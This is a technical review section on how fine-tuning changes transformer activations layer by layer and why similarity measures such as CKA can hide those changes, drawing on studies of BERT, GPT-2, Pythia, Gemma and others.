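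The choice of inputs can raise or lower the score. Merchant and colleagues found that fine-tuning changed BERT's activations strongly for text like the training data, but much less for sentences from other domains. A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal contracts and compares it with the base model on encyclopaedia articles may therefore get a score that understates the change on contracts. Similarly, a score computed on 1,000 ordinary texts provides very little evidence about rare or deliberately strange ones, such as an input built to defeat a safeguard.

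Averaging over tokens hides still more, including differences that a model's performance can depend on. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) studied π0.5, a fine-tuned model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It plans each stretch of movement with 50 tokens. The researchers averaged the activations over those tokens, passed the result through a sparse autoencoder and put the reconstruction back into the model. The normalised error was at most 5%, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the average no longer distinguished between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

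## Why later layers change more

Fine-tuning usually changes activations most near the output, and there are three main explanations for this. Later layers may do more task-specific work. Their weights may receive larger updates because they are closer to the loss, the error score that training is meant to reduce. Or changes may accumulate, because each layer receives input already altered by changes in earlier layers and then adds its own change.

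All three explanations can be true at once, but they affect reuse differently. If specialisation is the cause, the middle layers should stay stable under most training methods. If update size is the cause, a different learning rate or optimiser could move the change to other layers. If accumulation is the cause, a middle layer stays stable only if the trained layers below it do. In the largest experiment on this question, Billa found that making the updates equal removed the pattern in some models but not in others.

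### Do later layers do more of the task?

*Layer-Wise Evolution of Representations in Fine-Tuned Transformers* (2025) compares BERT's features before and after fine-tuning. Layer 3 held broad semantic structure that changed little, while layer 12, the last, specialised in the new task and lost most of its general features. This fits the specialisation explanation but doesn't establish it, since a layer that changed for another reason could also look specialised afterwards.

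Li and colleagues found a mismatch between the layers that changed most and those that contributed most to the task, which seems to count against specialisation. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the right answer, using normal inputs and corrupted ones, such as a review with its emotional words masked. The components joined by the top 400 connections were enough to preserve at least 90% of performance.

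However, the method finds every component the task uses, including those that already worked well in the base model and didn't need to change, so the mismatch isn't a decisive objection.

### Do later layers receive larger updates?

Training works backwards from the loss to compute a gradient for each weight, which gives the direction to move the weight and how strongly the loss responds. Zhao and colleagues suggest that gradients are strongest at the output and weaken as they pass back through earlier layers, which would explain why the late layers' weights changed most in their measurements. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) also reports larger weight changes in later layers, in a transformer trained on orbital trajectories. Fine-tuning changed the weights of blocks 0 to 4 by less than 2% of their norm, and those of blocks 5 to 10 by more than 10%.

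These figures show that late weights moved further, but not that the gradients faded on the way down. How gradients travel depends on where the network applies LayerNorm, a step that rescales a vector to a standard size. BERT normalises the residual stream after each addition (Post-LN). GPT-2 and most later language models normalise only the input to each attention or MLP step (Pre-LN). In simplified form:

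$$\text{Post-LN: } h_{l+1} = \mathrm{LN}(h_l + f_l(h_l)) \qquad \text{Pre-LN: } h_{l+1} = h_l + f_l(\mathrm{LN}(h_l))$$

*On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020) reports that expected gradients in untrained networks grow towards the output with Post-LN but are about the same size in every layer with Pre-LN. *NormFormer* (2021), however, reports significantly larger gradients in the early layers of a 12-layer Pre-LN model at the start of training. *Understanding the Difficulty of Training Transformers* (2020) also derives larger gradients for the early layers of an untrained Pre-LN network.

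All of these results concern networks at or near their random starting weights, but a trained model may behave differently. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) ranked the individual entries of LoRA's matrix $B$ by gradient size at the start of fine-tuning, using trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights. Between 70% and 98% of the top entries were in layers 0 to 4, far from the loss.

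AdamW, the optimiser Billa used, divides each weight's step by a running average of its recent gradient size. This removes much of the difference between layers, so larger gradients don't always produce larger updates. How far the weights move then depends more on whether the gradient keeps pointing the same way, because steps in conflicting directions cancel out.

*NormTune* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found a conflict of this kind when training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on long worked solutions. In the early layers, the gradients from words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively" opposed those from ordinary words, which weakened the updates. The total weight change was about six times as large in the most altered layers as in the least altered, both in full fine-tuning and in LoRA-like methods. So layers can receive very unequal updates for reasons other than their distance from the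 loss.

### How changes accumulate in the residual stream

Let $\delta_l = h^*_l - h_l$ be the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations as they enter layer $l$. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so the difference after the layer is

$$\delta_{l+1} = \delta_l + f^*_l(h^*_l) - f_l(h_l)$$

Adding and subtracting $f_l(h^*_l)$, which is what the old layer would have produced from the new input, splits this into three parts:

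$$\delta_{l+1} = \underbrace{\delta_l}_{\text{change before the layer}} + \underbrace{f^*_l(h^*_l) - f_l(h^*_l)}_{\text{change in the layer's function}} + \underbrace{f_l(h^*_l) - f_l(h_l)}_{\text{response to changed input}}$$

The split is exact for any network with a residual stream. *TuCo* (Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques, 2025) uses the middle term to define how much fine-tuning contributes at each layer.

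Suppose fine-tuning changes every layer's function equally, by an amount of size $e$, in directions that have nothing to do with one another. Ignore the layers' responses to changed input. In a space with thousands of dimensions, unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so the sizes combine as in Pythagoras's theorem:

$$\|\delta\| \approx \sqrt{e^2 + e^2 + \dots + e^2} = e\sqrt{l}$$

After 4 layers the difference is about $2e$, and after 32 layers it is about $5.7e$. Layer 32 therefore appears to have changed almost three times as much as layer 4, although training changed both layers equally. If all the changes pointed the same way, the differences would be $4e$ and $32e$.

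This example explains why the raw distance would grow with depth, but not necessarily why a similarity score would fall. The residual stream vector also gets longer as layers add to it. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives that the forward output of a Pre-LN transformer grows linearly with depth. If that growth is in variance, the vector's length grows roughly as $\sqrt{l}$, as the accumulated change does. The change would then be the same fraction of the activation at every depth, and scores that ignore overall scale, such as CKA, would stay about level.

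Those scores would worsen towards the output only if something else happened, such as the late layers' functions changing more, the changes pointing in similar directions, or the layers amplifying the differences they receive. In a Post-LN model such as BERT, each normalisation rescales the earlier changes along with the rest of the stream, so the square-root rule doesn't apply. This argument combines the formula with a result for idealised networks. None of the studies here tests it directly, and trained models may depart from it.

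There is good evidence that late layers depend on changes in earlier layers. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) split five base models and their instruction-tuned versions at about 60% of their depth, then ran each model's late layers on activations from either version's early layers. At the first token where the two versions disagreed, Zhou measured how strongly the output favoured the instruction-tuned model's choice over the base model's.

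Replacing the base model's late layers with the instruction-tuned ones raised this score by 0.759 when the activations came from the base model, and by 2.439 when they came from the instruction-tuned model. About two thirds of the late layers' effect therefore required changed activations from earlier layers. This means the size of the "change in the layer's function" in the formula depends on which model supplies the input.

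How much the late layers depend on the early ones varies with the training, even when models learn the same responses. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers raised the score on mathematical prompts by 3.430 on the base model's activations and 3.275 on OpenMath2's own, so they worked just as well without changes to the earlier layers. In a controlled test, Zhou trained pairs of LoRA models to give identical responses, one to ordinary instructions and the other to invented codes such as "::DAX::". The codes made the late layers depend more on the early ones, by 5.564 points in Qwen3-4B and 4.181 in Llama-3.1-8B.

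Sehanobish and Lovering provide evidence that differences grow as activations pass through the layers. They used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems to train only the LoRA entries with the highest gradients. They then used the model's output step to convert each layer's activations into predicted tokens. The predictions changed most in the later layers, even though most of the trained entries were in the first five. However, the output step is suited to the last layer's activations, so this method may miss changes in the early layers.

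### Billa's 240 fine-tuning runs

Billa measured the pattern across 15 models with up to 6.9 billion weights. They included transformers that read text in both directions (BERT and RoBERTa), transformers that predict the next token (OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and CodeGen) and two models of other designs, Mamba and RWKV. Nine smaller models account for 226 of the 240 runs. Billa used the other 14 to check whether the results held in six larger models.

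All the training text came from Wikipedia, but the objectives differed. Some runs continued the model's original training, with BERT predicting masked words and GPT-2 predicting the next token. Others trained the model to fill in missing spans of text or, for BERT, to judge whether one sentence followed another. The remaining runs used SimCSE or Barlow Twins, which Billa classes as contrastive objectives. SimCSE trains a model to give similar vectors to two versions of the same sentence and different vectors to different sentences.

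Billa compared each model before and after training on 290 mathematical and relational inputs, at seven depths from 10% to 100%. For each run, Billa fitted a straight line to the seven Procrustes distances. A positive slope means that change increased towards the output. The main set had 190 runs before any control on update size. These included full fine-tuning with different learning-rate schedules, LoRA, and runs with the normalisation weights or the bottom half of the layers frozen.

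Of the 190 slopes, 189 were positive. The exception, at −0.03, was for CodeGen trained with Barlow Twins and frozen normalisation weights. The pattern also held in the larger models. For next-token prediction, slopes ranged from 0.179 to 0.219 across four sizes of OPT and from 0.131 to 0.174 across four sizes of Pythia, though the models above 1.4 billion weights were fine-tuned only with LoRA.

The slope can be positive even when the middle layers changed most. In the standard SimCSE run on the smallest Pythia, the distance was 0.13 at 10% depth, 1.18 at 40% and 0.57 at the output. The slope was positive because the earliest layer barely changed, but the middle of the network changed about twice as much as the end. At 40% depth, the model's CKA similarity to the base model was only 0.08. The "189 of 190" result therefore doesn't guarantee that the middle layers are stable.

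### Making every layer's update the same relative size

To test whether larger late updates cause the pattern, Billa rescaled the weight changes after every training step. If the optimiser changed layer $l$'s weights by $\Delta W_l$, the adjusted step was

$$W_l^{\text{new}} = W_l^{\text{old}} + \tau \, \frac{\|W_l^{\text{old}}\|}{\|\Delta W_l\|} \, \Delta W_l, \qquad \tau = 0.001$$

Every layer therefore moved by 0.1% of its weight norm at each step, in the direction the optimiser chose. If unequal update sizes fully explained the slope, it should disappear.

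| Model | Block design | Training objective | Standard slope | Slope with equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Sequential | Masked words | 0.265 | 0.238 |
| BERT-base | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.546 | 0.668 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | Next token | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| OPT-125M | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.332 | −0.233 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | Next token | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| GPT-2 medium | Sequential | SimCSE | 0.849 | −0.006 |
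| Pythia-160M | Parallel | Next token | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | Missing spans | 0.179 | 0.018 |
| Pythia-160M | Parallel | SimCSE | 0.418 | −0.106 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | Next token | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| CodeGen-350M | Parallel | SimCSE | 0.397 | −0.146 |
| OPT-1.3B | Sequential | Next token | 0.219 | 0.099 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Parallel | Next token | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In BERT, the slope hardly depended on update size. In OPT-125M and GPT-2, equal updates made it steeper for next-token prediction. In Pythia-160M, equal updates removed the slope, but the middle layers changed most. The distance rose from 0.37 at 10% depth to 0.96 at 40%, then fell to 0.48 at the output.

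Billa reports that, across the five smaller models, the slope stayed positive in 10 of 12 cases with sequential blocks and 2 of 8 with parallel blocks. The second count excludes Pythia's slope of 0.018 for missing spans, which another count in the paper includes. Including it makes the total 3 of 8, but a slope so close to zero is weak evidence either way.

The results from larger models weaken the contrast further. For next-token prediction with equal updates, the slope in Pythia rose from zero at 160 million weights to 0.265 at 1.4 billion, while the slope in OPT fell from 0.296 at 125 million to 0.099 at 1.3 billion, so the larger Pythia model had the steeper slope. One run per model isn't enough to show how the slope changes with size in general, but these results do show that the slopes in small models don't reliably predict those in larger ones.

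### Block design and the training objective

In a sequential block, the MLP receives the stream after attention has added to it. In a parallel block, attention and the MLP both receive the same stream, and the layer adds the two results. Writing $A$ for attention and $M$ for the MLP, and leaving out normalisation, the two designs are

$$\text{Sequential: } f(h) = A(h) + M(h + A(h)) \qquad \text{Parallel: } f(h) = A(h) + M(h)$$

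In a sequential block, a change in attention alters the input to the same layer's MLP, whereas in a parallel block it reaches an MLP only in the next layer. Changes therefore have more chances to compound in a sequential model, which could help explain the steeper slopes in the small sequential models. Billa suggests instead that sequential blocks specialise more with depth, but doesn't claim to have demonstrated this. OPT, GPT-2, Pythia and CodeGen also differ in training data and tokenisers, so the block design may not be responsible at all.

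With the control, SimCSE lost its positive slope in all four small next-token models. Billa attributes this to SimCSE producing almost no gradient in their early layers. The control still forces those layers to move by 0.1% at each step, so it magnifies tiny, mostly random updates. In OPT-125M, the distance at 10% depth was 1.19 with the control and 0.009 in the standard run. The negative slope is therefore largely a product of the control and is weak evidence of how SimCSE normally changes a model.

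Under ordinary training, the slope tended to be steeper when the new objective was further from the original one. Billa estimated this distance before training by comparing the gradients that the two objectives produced at the last layer on the same text. Distance and slope were positively correlated in eight of nine models, which would have about a 4% chance of happening if they were unrelated.

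The steepest average slope in BERT-base, 1.09, came from the task of judging whether one sentence followed another. BERT already had a classifier for this task, but it labeled 88% of the inputs as true pairs when only half were. Its mistakes were so consistent that the gradients pointed in similar directions on most inputs.

This training also changed the middle of the network. When all layers had the same learning rate, CKA at 60% depth fell to 0.29, whereas continued training on masked words left it at 0.98. When the learning rate instead fell by 5% with each layer towards the input, CKA after this training was 0.81. The same layer of the same model can therefore change very little or a great deal, depending on the objective and the learning rates.

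Architecture had more influence on how far the change spread. Averaged over objectives and training methods, the last layer accounted for about 41% of the CKA change in BERT-base, 47% in Pythia-160M, 56% in CodeGen, 98% in GPT-2 and 100% in OPT. These are shares of the summed change at the seven measured depths, not at every layer.

The last two figures also depend partly on the choice of score. CKA barely falls when the angle it measures changes slightly, so small changes in earlier layers show up as almost zero. Calculating the same share from Procrustes distances gives a less extreme result. In the standard next-token runs, the last layer accounts for about 56% of the change in OPT-125M and 62% in GPT-2, so the change is still concentrated there, but earlier layers change too.

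### What equal updates leave unequal

A slope that survives the control could come from accumulation, specialisation or both, though Billa treats it as a sign of "intrinsic" structure in the model. Even when updates are equal, each layer passes on the change it received and adds its own, as in the example with changes of size $e$, and later layers may amplify the result.

Weight changes of the same size can also have very different effects. When Sehanobish and Lovering trained randomly chosen LoRA entries with reinforcement learning, those entries moved about as far as the deliberately selected ones did, but the model's predictions barely changed. An update of 0.1% might change one layer's behaviour a lot and another's hardly at all. Billa acknowledges this and suggests a control that takes more computation but would make each update affect the output equally.

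The equalised runs also differed from the standard ones in other ways. Billa chose the 0.1% step to produce a similar amount of overall change, but for next-token prediction in Pythia-160M, the distance at 40% depth was 0.96 with equal updates and 0.09 without. The standard runs used learning rates that fell by 5% per layer towards the input, so part of the imbalance that the control removed came from the training schedule. But the schedule didn't create the pattern, because slopes were also positive when every layer had the same learning rate.

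The runs with a frozen bottom half provide a separate check on accumulation, which Billa doesn't discuss. If changes in the lower layers' weights caused most of the change at the output, freezing those layers should greatly reduce it. But when BERT-base, OPT-125M, GPT-2, Pythia-160M and CodeGen continued their original training, freezing the bottom half reduced the distance at the output by only 6% to 16%, compared with training all layers at one learning rate. The upper layers may have changed more to compensate, but large changes at the output don't require weight changes throughout the network.

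The frozen layers' activations changed too, presumably because the word embeddings below them were still training. In BERT-base, the distance grew from 0.058 at 10% depth to 0.090 at 40%, even though the weights in between were frozen. In GPT-2, it shrank from 0.091 to 0.016. Layers can therefore amplify a change in their input or reduce it relative to the rest of the residual stream, depending on the model.

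None of Billa's runs used instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, which produce most chat models. The results therefore can't show how much of the late change in a model such as OLMo2 comes from larger updates. Accumulation may matter more in such models than in Billa's runs, since the late layers of all five instruction-tuned models that Zhou tested worked much better on activations that training had already changed.

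## Why a high similarity score does not show that a layer is unchanged

Suppose a layer outputs (10, 1) for every true sentence and (10, −1) for every false one, and fine-tuning swaps the two. Each new vector still points almost the same way as the old one, because the large first entry is the same:

$$\cos = \frac{10 \times 10 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{101} \times \sqrt{101}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

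Linear CKA is exactly 1, because true and false sentences are as far apart as before. But a probe that reads the second entry to tell true from false is now wrong every time.

A newly trained probe would be right every time, so the layer still contains the information. The model may now treat true sentences as false if the later layers haven't changed to match, but changes to those layers affect neither score.

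Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, not two, but several studies have found changes in real models that barely affect the usual similarity scores.

### Large changes in sparse features

In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fully fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B, a 26-layer model that already followed instructions, each on a different task. The tasks were judging whether one sentence follows from another (MultiNLI), solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K), refusing harmful requests (WildJailbreak) and calling software tools. Chopra used 2,000 training examples for each of the first three tasks but only 50 for tool calling. Chopra then compared each copy with the original model on held-out examples of its task, using first the raw activations and then the feature coefficients from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) trained on the original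 model.

| Training task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 13 | Raw, layer 22 | SAE, layer 7 | SAE, layer 13 | SAE, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.957 | 0.873 |

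All of these are cosine similarities at the end of training. The SAE figures come from the largest of three dictionaries, which has 262,144 features. The two smaller dictionaries showed the same pattern.

A raw score of 0.96 is less reassuring than it looks. If two vectors have the same length, the length of the difference between them, as a share of that length, is

$$\frac{\|h^* - h\|}{\|h\|} = \sqrt{2(1 - \cos)}$$

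Training on MultiNLI moved a typical activation at layer 22 by about 28% of its length, even though the cosine similarity between the activations before and after training was 0.96.

The SAE magnifies this difference in two ways. Its encoder first subtracts a fixed vector, which can remove much of what all activations share. In the true-or-false example, subtracting (10, 0) would turn a cosine of 0.98 into −1. The encoder also sets a feature's coefficient to zero unless it passes a threshold, so a small change in the activation can switch a feature on or off.

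Because of the threshold, a random change of the same size might switch many features on or off too, and Chopra doesn't report that control. The study also doesn't give the SAE's reconstruction error on the fine-tuned models, so we can't tell how well its coefficients describe the new activations. The score of 0.557 is therefore good evidence that the raw score didn't reflect every change, but only weak evidence of how much the model's processing changed.

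To find out which features had changed, Chopra subtracted the original activations from the fine-tuned ones, token by token, removed the average difference, and computed the main directions in which the activations had moved. At layer 7, one direction accounted for 68% to 89% of the variation, depending on the task. At layer 22, the figure was only 17% to 33%, so the later changes were more varied. Chopra then nudged the original activations along each direction $v_i$ by one standard deviation of the movement,

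$$\tilde{h} = h + \frac{\sigma_i}{\sqrt{N}} \, v_i$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the direction's singular value and $N$ the number of tokens, and counted the features that switched on or off.

Chopra concludes from these counts that safety training, unlike the other tasks, mainly changes early layers, since it flipped 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But these totals come from only three directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, because the method keeps the ten most frequently flipped features for each direction with an unusually high count. By both similarity scores, safety training changed layer 22 more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The finding that MultiNLI training disrupted features for computer code is similarly weak, since the reported 40% is four features out of ten. The study also covers only one small model and three of its layers.

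A similarity score that averages over the whole activation will tend to miss a change confined to a few features. *SAE as a Crystal Ball* (2026) provides some evidence of such concentrated changes in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on a mathematical reasoning dataset, the changes at layer 25 were mostly in a small subset of SAE features, which were tied to specific abilities.

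### Features that change their role

Activations can change a lot while the old dictionary still fits them, if fine-tuning changes when features are active but not the features themselves. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on six base models and their chat versions, from the Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs on the base models at about 35%, 55% and 75% depth, with 100 active features per token. These SAEs left only 2 to 3 percentage points more variance unexplained on the chat models than on the base models, so a bad fit is a less likely explanation here than in Chopra's study.

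The researchers ran both versions of each model on the same ordinary text. Cosine similarity between the two versions was below 0.9 for 13.0% of tokens in the early layers, 17.1% in the middle layers and 12.7% in the late layers (medians across the six pairs). By this count, the middle layers were the least stable.

For these divergent tokens, Galichin and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got values between 0.1 and 0.5. If each model had 100 active features, the two would share about 18 to 67 of them. As with Chopra's result, a control would help, because two activations from the same model with a cosine below 0.9 might share just as few features.

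A case study of refusal gives stronger evidence that such changes matter. The researchers computed a refusal direction at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B by subtracting the average activation on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. They listed the 64 SAE features that responded most selectively to harmful requests in the chat model, and did the same for the base model. Only five features were on both lists. They used each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, then used each approximation to change the chat model's behaviour.

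| Intervention on the chat model | Features chosen from the chat model | Features chosen from the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the direction: share of safe responses to harmful requests (1.0 before) | about 0.1 | about 0.7 |
| Add the direction: share of harmless requests refused | about 0.5 | below 0.05 |

The base model's dictionary already contained the features that controlled refusal in the chat model, but most of them weren't among the features that best identified harmful requests in the base model. Formatting may explain some of the difference, because the chat model received its usual chat template and the base model received a plainer layout.

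### Dictionaries trained on both models

An SAE trained only on the base model has no entry for a feature that first appears during fine-tuning. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one dictionary from both models. In the version that *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes, each model has its own encoder ($E$ for the base model, $E^*$ for the fine-tuned one) and its own decoder ($G$ and $G^*$), but both decoders use the same list of coefficients $z$:

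$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\frac{E h + E^* h^*}{2}\right), \qquad \hat{h} = G z, \qquad \hat{h}^* = G^* z$$

TopK keeps the largest coefficients (chosen across a whole batch of inputs) and sets the rest to zero. Every feature $i$ then has one direction in the base model, $g_i$, and another in the fine-tuned model, $g_i^*$, and their relative length indicates where the feature belongs:

$$R_i = \frac{\|g_i\|}{\|g_i\| + \|g_i^*\|}$$

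A value near 1 means that only the base model has the feature, a value near 0 that only the fine-tuned model has it, and a value near 0.5 that both do. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Robustness in Finetuned Reasoning Models* found that fine-tuning on step-by-step reasoning repurposed shared features and suppressed features specific to the base model.

These labels can mark a shared concept as new, or a new concept as shared. Earlier crosscoders were trained with an L1 penalty, which grows with the total size of the coefficients. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) found that this penalty made some concepts look new in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B when the base model had them too. Switching to BatchTopK, which keeps only the largest coefficients across each batch, greatly reduced the problem.

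The relative length can also make a changed feature look unchanged. In the true-or-false example, a crosscoder could learn one feature for true sentences, with direction (0, 1) in the base model and (0, −1) in the fine-tuned one. Both vectors have length 1, so $R = 0.5$ and the feature counts as shared, although its direction has reversed. The angle between the two vectors would reveal the reversal.

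A simpler method is to train an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE) on activations from both models and compare how active each feature is in each. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this for their model trained on bad medical advice. Of the 20 features whose activity changed most, eight had become less active. None of those eight was among the 20 most active features in the fine-tuned model, so examining that model alone would have missed them.

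### Traces of the training data in the middle layer

CKA ignores any shift in the average activation, but that shift can carry a lot of information. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model and its original on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens.

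Those averages were enough to identify the training topic. The researchers inserted them into a prompt that leads the model to name a token related to the inserted vector. Depending on the model, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training data. One model had learned a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers, and its top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". An AI agent that received these clues and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. With 50 prompts but no clues, it identified the purpose for 39%.

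The shift also affected the models' predictions. In three fine-tuned models, the researchers replaced only the part of each activation along the average difference with the original model's. Predictions on the fine-tuning data got worse in all three models, but predictions on ordinary text improved in two of them, which suggests that the models had overfitted to the topic.

This is direct evidence of a meaningful change in the middle layer, but it applies mainly to narrow training. Adding one unrelated text for every ten training examples weakened the traces considerably, and broad chat training left few or none. More realistic training for a specialised field left traces of intermediate strength. Many of the models that safety researchers build for experiments are narrowly trained, so their middle layers may be less stable than those of a commercial chat model.

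The arrangement of activations can also keep changing after simple summaries of it have stopped changing. In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues (2026) used LoRA to train four models with 1 to 7 billion weights on helpful conversations, harmless ones or a mixture. At each checkpoint, they treated the final-token activations for 750 prompts as a cloud of points. They analyzed this cloud with persistent homology, which joins points within a set distance of each other, gradually increases that distance, and records when clusters merge and when loops appear and close.

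Most of the reorganisation happened early in training. The cloud's centre, total variance and average distance between points also changed early but soon settled, while the loops kept changing. In three of the four models, the refusal rate on harmful requests stayed at about 2% to 3% throughout. The main results come from the second-to-last of five measured layers, so they provide little evidence about the middle of the network. The centre, variance and average distance are also much cruder measures than CKA, which might have detected the later changes.

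### How CKA can move without a change in function

CKA can also be low when little of importance has changed. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, considered what happens when some inputs keep their activations and all the others move a distance $c$ in the same direction. If $S$ is the set that stays in place and $\rho \le \frac{1}{2}$ is its share of the inputs, then

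$$\lim_{c \to \infty} \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{\|\mathrm{mean}_{x \in S}\, x\|^2}{\mathrm{mean}_{x \in X}\, \|x\|^2} \cdot \sqrt{D}$$

where $D$ is the effective number of dimensions, a count that gives little weight to directions in which the activations hardly vary. Since CKA ignores a shift common to all inputs, moving every input but one is equivalent to moving that one the other way. With 10,000 inputs, $D = 100$ and an outlier that started at an average distance from the centre, the limit is about 0.001. Yet the other 9,999 inputs lie exactly as they did before, and the next layer can ignore the move entirely if its weights are at right angles to it.

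The researchers confirmed this on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. They moved some of the last layer's activations without moving any across the boundaries between classes. CKA fell to almost 0, but a single linear classifier could still classify both the original and moved activations with more than 90% accuracy.

Researchers also raised the CKA scores between a network's layers by retraining it to keep its original outputs while bringing the scores closer to a chosen target. In one run, CKA between the first and last layers became high, and accuracy fell only from 85.9% to 85.4%. In others, they made the grid of scores look like a Christmas tree or a goblin, again with almost no loss of accuracy. In one of the networks with raised scores, training had moved the representations of a group of images from a single class far away from the rest. A few extreme inputs can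 dominate the similarity tables of two layers and make the layers look alike, even if everything else differs.

Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't aim to manipulate CKA scores, and Davari and colleagues say they don't mean to discredit work that uses CKA. But they also compared three networks without manipulating the scores: one trained on correct labels, one trained on random labels and one left untrained. CKA between the early layers was fairly high, although the filters in those layers looked completely different and weren't equally useful. A high score in the early layers is therefore weak evidence that two networks process their inputs in the same way.

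### Choices that decide whether a layer counts as stable

Two researchers comparing the same pair of models can disagree about whether a layer is stable if they use different inputs or standards. Chopra used examples of the training task, while Galichin and colleagues used general text, so their scores aren't directly comparable. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that how well a similarity result carries over from one kind of input to another depends strongly on the networks' training objectives and less on their architecture or size.

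Averaging activations over tokens before comparing them can hide a change completely. If fine-tuning swaps the activations of two tokens in a text, (10, 1) and (10, −1), their average is (10, 0) before and after, and the cosine similarity of the averages is exactly 1. Comparing each token first and then averaging the scores avoids this cancellation, but it can still obscure large changes in a minority of tokens. If 15% of tokens have a cosine similarity of 0.80 and the rest 0.99, the average is 0.96. Token position also matters. Minder and colleagues generally found more information about the training topic at the first few tokens than at later ones, while Malhotra and colleagues found that differences between training objectives were concentrated near the last token.

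A large component that both models share can dominate the score even after centring. Take four inputs with activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1), and let fine-tuning reverse the second entry of the last two only. In the notation used earlier for CKA,

$$X^\top X = Y^\top Y = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 \\ 0 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad Y^\top X = \begin{pmatrix} 400 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad \mathrm{CKA} = \frac{400^2}{400^2 + 4^2} \approx 0.9999$$

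A probe on the second entry is now right for only half the inputs. Even a newly trained linear probe can't get all four right, because recovering the old value requires multiplying the signs of both entries. This barely lowers CKA, because CKA weights each direction by the square of its variance. The change is easier to notice in the Procrustes distance, which is 0.14 after centring and scaling. *Geometric Stability* (2026) found that removing only the leading component from synthetic data reduced CKA from 1.0 to 0.27, which shows how much of the score can depend on a single direction.

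The number of inputs affects the score that two unrelated layers would get by chance. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains that standard CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated activations when features far outnumber inputs, and recommends a corrected version. For unrelated activations with a normal distribution, the expected score is roughly

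$$\frac{D}{n + D}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $D$ again the effective number of dimensions. With 290 inputs, this is 0.73 if $D$ is 768 but only 0.06 if $D$ is 20. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also links the chance level to effective dimension and not to the layer's width.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) estimates the chance level by repeatedly shuffling which input in one model is paired with which input in the other and recomputing the score. This is a useful check on a low score, but a score above chance shows only that the two layers are related. We already know this about a fine-tuned model and its original, because one started as a copy of the other.

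There is also no natural threshold above which a layer counts as unchanged. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) proposed counting a change as detectable if it exceeds the typical distance between networks that differ only in their random starting weights. They then deleted components from the activations of BERT's last layer, starting with those that varied least.

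| Measure | Share of components deleted before the change became detectable | Probe accuracy at that point (80% before, 50% by guessing) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 70% |

By this standard, a layer could lose most of the information a probe relied on without CKA detecting any change. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) repeated the test on an image network, and CKA detected a change only after 99% of the components had been removed.

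The random-start baseline is also too weak a test for fine-tuning. Two networks trained from different starting weights don't share coordinates, so a probe built on one would normally fail on the other. A fine-tuned layer could resemble its base version more closely than those two networks resemble each other, and a probe built on the base could still fail on it. Repeating the fine-tuning with new random seeds gives a better estimate of ordinary variation, but it doesn't measure how far the layer has moved from the base model. If every run moves the layer in the same way, the runs will closely resemble one another and all differ from the base. Subtracting the variation between runs wouldn't remove that shared change.

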